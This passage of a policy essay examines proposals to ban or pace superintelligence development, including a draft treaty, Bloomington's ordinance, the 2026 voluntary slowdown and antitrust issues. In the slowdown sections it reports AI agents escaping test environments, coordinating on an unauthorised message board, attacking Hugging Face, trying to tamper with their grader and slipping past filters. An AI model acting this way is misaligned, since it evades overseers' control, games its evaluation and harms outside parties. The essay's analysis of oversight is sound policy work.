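Like John Robertson's argument for a right to do research, this view supports the draft treaty's limits on training better than its restrictions on studying algorithms. One clause looks especially hard to defend because it presumes that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. It would treat a student who miscalculated a training run as a threat to humanity.

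The philosopher Robert Nozick, a strong defender of individual rights, argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a society may forbid a risky activity but should compensate the people the ban disadvantages. The treaty's drafters suggest similar compensation for chips, since the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use. That requirement would not guarantee compensation for researchers who had to abandon their careers.

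Consent is harder to define when a risk affects everyone. Requiring everyone's agreement would let one person block the technology, while a majority vote would expose the minority to a danger it had rejected. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for strong public support. This is a workable compromise, but it would still expose some people to the risk against their will.

### How much surveillance a ban would need

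Monitoring large data centres would be fairly unintrusive. A site with 100,000 advanced chips is hard to hide because of its size and demand for electricity, and intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues expect the search to become quite difficult below about 100 chips, but their proposed treaty covers clusters as small as 17. To find those, governments would have to examine sales records, question technicians and sometimes send in the police. Raising the limit to several thousand chips would protect privacy much better, but it would allow prohibited training runs to finish within days.

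Chips that report how they are being used could eventually replace many inspections. The draft treaty estimates that secure versions would take another two to five years to develop. Meanwhile, inspectors would need access to training data that might include medical records or trade secrets. The treaty would protect this data by logging inspectors' access and forbidding them to take copies away.

Monitoring researchers is harder to defend than monitoring chips because it invades people's privacy. An agency looking for a forbidden idea would want to know what a scientist reads, writes and discusses with colleagues. The treaty's drafters hope that interviews and whistleblowers will be enough, but nothing in the draft guarantees that, and a government that suspected a rival of cheating would be tempted to use more intrusive methods.

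Monitoring might also have to expand beyond training, the treaty's main focus. The treaty's drafters wrote in 2025 that governments would have to control how people run models once a trained model could automate much of AI research. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints a press release in which the bill's sponsors warn that models can already automate research to build smarter AI. If the sponsors are right, inspectors would have to watch how people use existing models, which would affect far more people than a limit on training.

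### Who would control the controllers

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would initially run the executive council alone, and each could veto any decision. A university in Brazil would need both countries' inspectors to approve a medium-sized training run. The head of the treaty's technical body could immediately change which research is restricted, for up to 30 days. A government could abuse these powers to favour its own companies or stop a critic's research.

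Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because whoever controls the first obedient superintelligence could gain unrivalled military and economic power. They think one to ten people might end up in that position, with little public oversight. This is a serious reply if superintelligence is close and controllable, but the treaty's powers would exist immediately, whether or not that forecast came true. The ban would also protect the companies that already own the strongest models, since nobody could lawfully train a better one.

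Time limits and courts would reduce these dangers. The treaty would last until scientists had a proven record of solving safety problems, which would give the officials who judge that record a reason to keep finding it inadequate. A ban that lapsed unless legislatures renewed it every few years would put the burden of proof back on the governments that want the ban.

### Countries and companies that ignore the ban

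Raus argues that China and other adversaries would not obey a ban, and that a purely American one would leave the country exposed to cyberattacks while companies like DeepSeek kept improving their models. Scher and colleagues largely share this concern about acting alone. They estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Sanders and Casar's bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but its domestic ban would take effect even without them.

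To deal with rivals, the treaty would include China from the start and deny chips to countries that stay out. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. These means might include sabotage or an attack on a data centre. The threat of an attack might deter a small country, but against a nuclear power it could start the kind of war that belongs under E in the comparison.

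The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an encouraging precedent for most purposes. It has 191 members, and far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than people once feared. But India, Pakistan and Israel built them without joining, and North Korea built them after leaving. Humanity has survived those failures, but the case for an AI ban assumes that it might not survive a single superintelligence. An AI treaty with the same record would delay the danger without removing it. The delay would still be valuable if safety researchers used it well, so r could be substantial even for a treaty that eventually failed.

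### Where dangerous research begins

A limit on research lacks the clear boundary of a limit on computing power, because even safety research can make models more capable. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a method for training AI on people's judgements, partly to make systems do what people want. Companies later used it to turn language models into popular assistants. An official reading the early papers could have classified them as either safety or capabilities research.

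The draft treaty would allow only techniques on an approved list in training runs above 10^22 operations. This gives companies a clear rule, but it reverses the usual presumption by forbidding a new technique until an official approves it. The list would not apply to small experiments, so a professor running one would have to judge what is allowed from the vaguer ban on research towards superintelligence.

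Even defining superintelligence is difficult. An official summary of Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which could describe products already on sale. The version they announced on 23 September covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The change narrows the ban considerably, but a company would still need to know which domains count and which humans to compare its model with.

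### Bloomington's ordinance

On 10 June 2026, the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 9–0 for a non-binding resolution on AI. *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (City of Bloomington, 2026) called for a moratorium on developing artificial general intelligence until someone could guarantee its alignment with human values. The resolution's sponsor, councilmember Dave Rollo, introduced an enforceable ordinance in October.

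The ordinance defined superintelligence as technology "vastly outperforming any human" in intelligence and able to improve itself autonomously, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere*. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared this to banning drugs that are "too strong" without saying how strong that is. He thought existing AI might already qualify, while Rollo, who wrote the ordinance, said that superintelligence had not yet arrived. A company cannot know whether it is complying if even they disagree about whether the banned technology exists.

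The ordinance prohibited distributing or deploying superintelligence in the city, but not researching or building it. A laboratory in Bloomington could lawfully have developed a superintelligent system, while a company in California could have broken the law by letting a Bloomington resident log in to one. This distinction makes little sense as protection against a takeover, since a system able to disempower humanity would threaten Bloomington from anywhere. It did, however, leave the university free to do research.

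Before the vote, the council removed possible fines for users, because Rollo wanted to target developers and companies that deploy the technology. It also removed a requirement that 95% of eligible voters approve any repeal. RedState's *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026) still described the voting rule as part of the law, along with a condition that scientists first agree with 99.9999% certainty that the technology is safe. No complex technology could meet that condition, so it would amount to a permanent ban.

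The council passed the ordinance 7–0 on 4 November, with two members absent. The city could fine violators up to $2,500 a day or refer them to the county prosecutor. A year of fines would total about $900,000, and Rollo agreed that this would mean nothing to OpenAI. He also admitted that nobody could enforce the ban yet, but he hoped that hundreds of cities would pass similar laws and force higher levels of government to act.

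Mayor Kerry Thomson refused to sign the ordinance on 19 November. In her statement, printed in WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026), she asked how the city would identify violations and what authority it had to regulate them. She called the possible need to monitor private digital activity "especially troubling" because the city had recently strengthened its protections against government surveillance. She also worried that the ordinance could discourage researchers and entrepreneurs.

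Her objection about enforcement is the strongest. A police officer who saw an AI program on a shop's computer could not tell whether the model behind it was superintelligent, and the council had not said who would test it. The ordinance gave the city complete discretion over enforcement, which kept costs down but would have let officials choose whom to pursue. The privacy problem was real, but the city could have avoided it by acting only against companies that publicly offered a prohibited system. The threat to research was even smaller, though investors who had not read the text closely might not have known that.

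The council needed six of its nine members to override the veto, and seven had voted for the ordinance. It could have tried at its meeting on 2 December, but no report of an override had appeared by 5 December. *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* (Askins, 2026) reports that Rollo said he still hoped to write a version the mayor would sign.

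A revised ordinance could rely on a published computing threshold or test results from the federal government's AI centre, so police would not have to judge a model's intelligence. It could also cover things the city controls. Cate suggested rules for the technology city departments buy and for cameras over the roads. Bloomington could enforce such rules, but they would not stop a company from building superintelligence elsewhere.

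## The voluntary slowdown of September 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, two of the leading AI companies slowed some of their own work after their models had escaped from tests. No law required this, and Bloomington's council could not make any AI company slow down.

The most serious escape led to the July attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents got out of a closed test environment, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. They also tried to tamper with the system grading them.

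### From the employees' letter to the pledges

On 28 July, four days after Nvidia published its letter on open weights, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted Washington to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The AI Daily Brief reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories argued that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone.

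OpenAI did slow down alone three weeks later, but only partly. It had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, for two weeks on models it was preparing for customers. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reported that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. One reason was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might cross OpenAI's own "critical" threshold for hacking ability. By 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra anyway. Anthropic also suspended some hacking tests and high-risk training in August, then resumed most of its training with tighter monitoring, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), which cited Axios.

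On 9 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both companies, resigned from Anthropic. In a post that spread widely, he wrote that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had meanwhile told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a pause with its rivals.

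Amodei (2026) published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, within days of Coxon's resignation. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from their misbehaviour. He believed an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger because current models show researchers what can go wrong.

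He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they could inspect training as well as finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step and did not promise to slow its training by any stated amount.

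Altman said the same day that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the essay without making a similar commitment. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new abilities from the public.

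### OpenAI's pause and the White House accord

On 20 September an OpenAI agent found a gap in the filters around its training environment and reached a public chatbot outside. The company's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. Five days later OpenAI announced that it had paused training and testing of its newest models, as well as internal use in which they could operate software tools. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that ChatGPT and the service for business customers continued as usual. OpenAI said it would abandon the affected training run and start a new one with more safety measures. On 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because of safety concerns.

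The next day President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control: monitoring of its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the findings. The accord is voluntary for now, but the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a line saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding".

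None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no agreed method of testing. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits.

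| Commitment | What it covers | How long | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August slowdown | Reinforcement learning on models for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks for the first, no end date for the second | OpenAI |
| Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Access to training and safety practices, with no limit on speed | Permanent | Outside evaluators |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and testing of its most capable models | Until it had added safeguards | OpenAI |
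| White House accord | Internal controls and audits at six companies | No end date | Outside auditors and company boards |

### What had changed by December

OpenAI's pause seems to have lasted about two months at most. In November the company released a successor to the model it had withheld, GPT-6.2 Astra. On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* referred to the pause in the past tense and said, without giving figures, that it had come "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI was also short of computing power in September and had stopped new sign-ups for its $200 subscription, so a break in training may have eased the shortage.

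No published measure shows that AI progress slowed. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced weaknesses in internet cryptography found while testing unreleased models, so both companies were still working on systems stronger than those they sold. Progress might have been faster without the pause, but nobody outside the companies can tell.

OpenAI has started publishing a figure that could eventually help, called perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely options, so lower is better. In November Pachocki proposed that companies agree on perplexity limits, among other measures, and not go past them until researchers can understand and monitor models better. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI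 development* reported that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it would start.

Perplexity is easy to compute, but companies can compare their figures only if they test on the same text. It could also miss some dangerous progress, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI accepts that companies would also need other tests.

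The evaluators have begun work. Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. The magazine also questioned the independence of METR, which Amodei had named as a possible evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed the evaluators but wrote on 2 December that neither company was giving them the full employee-like access it had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. That weakens the most concrete of the September pledges, because evaluators can't confirm that a company has slowed a training run they can't see.

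### One developer's choice and an agreement among rivals

A developer that chooses not to train or release a model does not breach the software-freedom norm, which limits what other people may forbid. A company that holds back is using the same freedom as one that goes ahead. Even the GNU Project does not object to people keeping their own programs private. Customers who wanted GPT-6.1 Astra had no right to it and could turn to a competitor.

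If all the competitors agree to hold back together, those customers have no other supplier, so the companies are limiting other people's choices as well as their own. The state has still not forbidden anyone to write software, and a newcomer outside the agreement can carry on. But the companies could limit outsiders too if a chipmaker such as Nvidia joined them and refused to sell chips to anyone who had not signed.

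American antitrust law draws a similar distinction. The Sherman Act of 1890 generally lets a company decide what to make, but it forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, whatever the justification. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. In comments to regulators, the Mercatus Center suggests asking whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation.

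An agreement to share reports of escaped agents would probably pass that test, since it makes everyone's products safer and leaves each company free to compete. An agreement that nobody will train a more capable model before a certain date is much harder to defend, because its purpose is to slow innovation. Even a good motive may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, who had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the Sherman Act does not allow the defense that competition itself is dangerous. Companies that say a race between them could cause a catastrophe make a very similar argument.

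### The subscribers' suit and the request for a waiver

On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

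To win, the subscribers would have to prove an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough even to start such a case without facts that suggest they agreed. Two of the four defendants had only endorsed an essay, and admitting evaluators does not reduce what a company sells. The subscribers' best evidence is probably that Altman discussed a joint pause with his staff, and that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. However, companies can work together on safety without agreeing on a pace of development.

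Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Lehane saw no need for one. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

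The legal scholar Nicholas Felstead had taken the companies' difficulty more seriously, warning in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating even when cooperation would plainly do good. An article in Lawfare listed remedies short of a broad antitrust exemption. Congress could protect safety work by statute, as it already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, or regulators could promise to apply the rule of reason to good-faith safety research.

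In November, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needs special protection. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

That seems right for conversations about safety. Guidance would do less for an agreement to limit capabilities, because private plaintiffs could still sue, and those who win antitrust cases can collect triple damages. Holland & Knight found that existing laws protecting joint research offer only partial protection. Companies that wanted to set a binding pace together would therefore probably need an act of Congress. Congress could also set the pace itself, and companies that obeyed the law would not be colluding. But a compulsory limit, unlike a voluntary one, would face the objection that nobody should need permission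 to do research.

### Florida's attempt to stop OpenAI

The subscribers were suing OpenAI because they thought its slowdown was illegal. Florida, by contrast, wanted a court to bar the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Such an order would legally require something OpenAI had partly promised. It would cover development as well as release, so it would restrict open-ended capabilities research more directly than most laws passed so far. A court order has some advantages over a general ban, because the state has to present evidence about one company's conduct and the company can answer it. OpenAI's own disclosures would supply much of that evidence, which might discourage other developers from reporting their accidents so openly. An order against OpenAI alone would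 also leave its competitors free to continue.

### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

The American Conservative called Amodei's plan a cartel that would burden new companies with rules only rich ones can afford. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, also objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Amodei had answered an earlier version of this charge in August by telling critics that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, Fortune reported.

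The reply is sound for the September pledges, which bound only the companies that made them, so a smaller competitor could keep training and catch up. The reply is weaker if the same measures become compulsory for everyone. Anthropic's contract with Accenture averages $200 million a year, far more than most start-ups could pay, so a law requiring developers to admit evaluators would need to exempt small developers or allow a much cheaper form of inspection.

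The effect on competition also depends on whether companies limit the rate of progress or the level of capability. Suppose the leader scores 100 on a test and its rival scores 80. If neither may gain more than 10 points a year, the rival can't catch up as long as the leader gains the full 10. If nobody may exceed 105 until monitoring improves, the rival can almost catch up. Amodei's second step includes limits on the rate of progress, and he wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". Pachocki's thresholds limit the level of capability, so they would protect the leaders less.

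### Developers that decline to slow down

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each gains by continuing while the others slow down. If each expects the rest to continue, none slows down.

OpenAI's pause shows that the dilemma does not always hold, since a company will sometimes accept a disadvantage after a frightening accident. The bird flu researchers also paused voluntarily in 2012, but they belonged to a small field. AI companies compete for customers and investors and cannot easily see what their rivals are doing. OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed similar standards.

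Voluntary restraint works best against accidents inside a laboratory that is looking for them. OpenAI stopped its newest models within five days of the September escape, faster than any legislature could have acted, and no court had to decide whether training is speech. But voluntary restraint depends on managers listening to bad news. According to Lau and colleagues, *The New York Times* reported on 29 September that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing to keep releases on schedule.

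The voluntary slowdown does not restrain a developer that refuses to take part. Musk did not expect research to slow. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reported that Trump rejected a national slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. One-sided restraint could even increase the danger, as could a ban that only careful developers obeyed.

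The companies that slowed down do not claim that their pledges can replace legislation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for both collective action by the laboratories and government intervention. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a federal law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing more generally. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he believes companies can build AI safely.

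Unlike the September pledges, a federal law could bind SpaceXAI and Meta without their agreement. It could not bind a laboratory in Beijing, so the United States would still need an agreement with China or controls on chips to slow development there. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. The White House accord remains the only commitment that all six American companies have made together, and it does not limit how fast they train new models.
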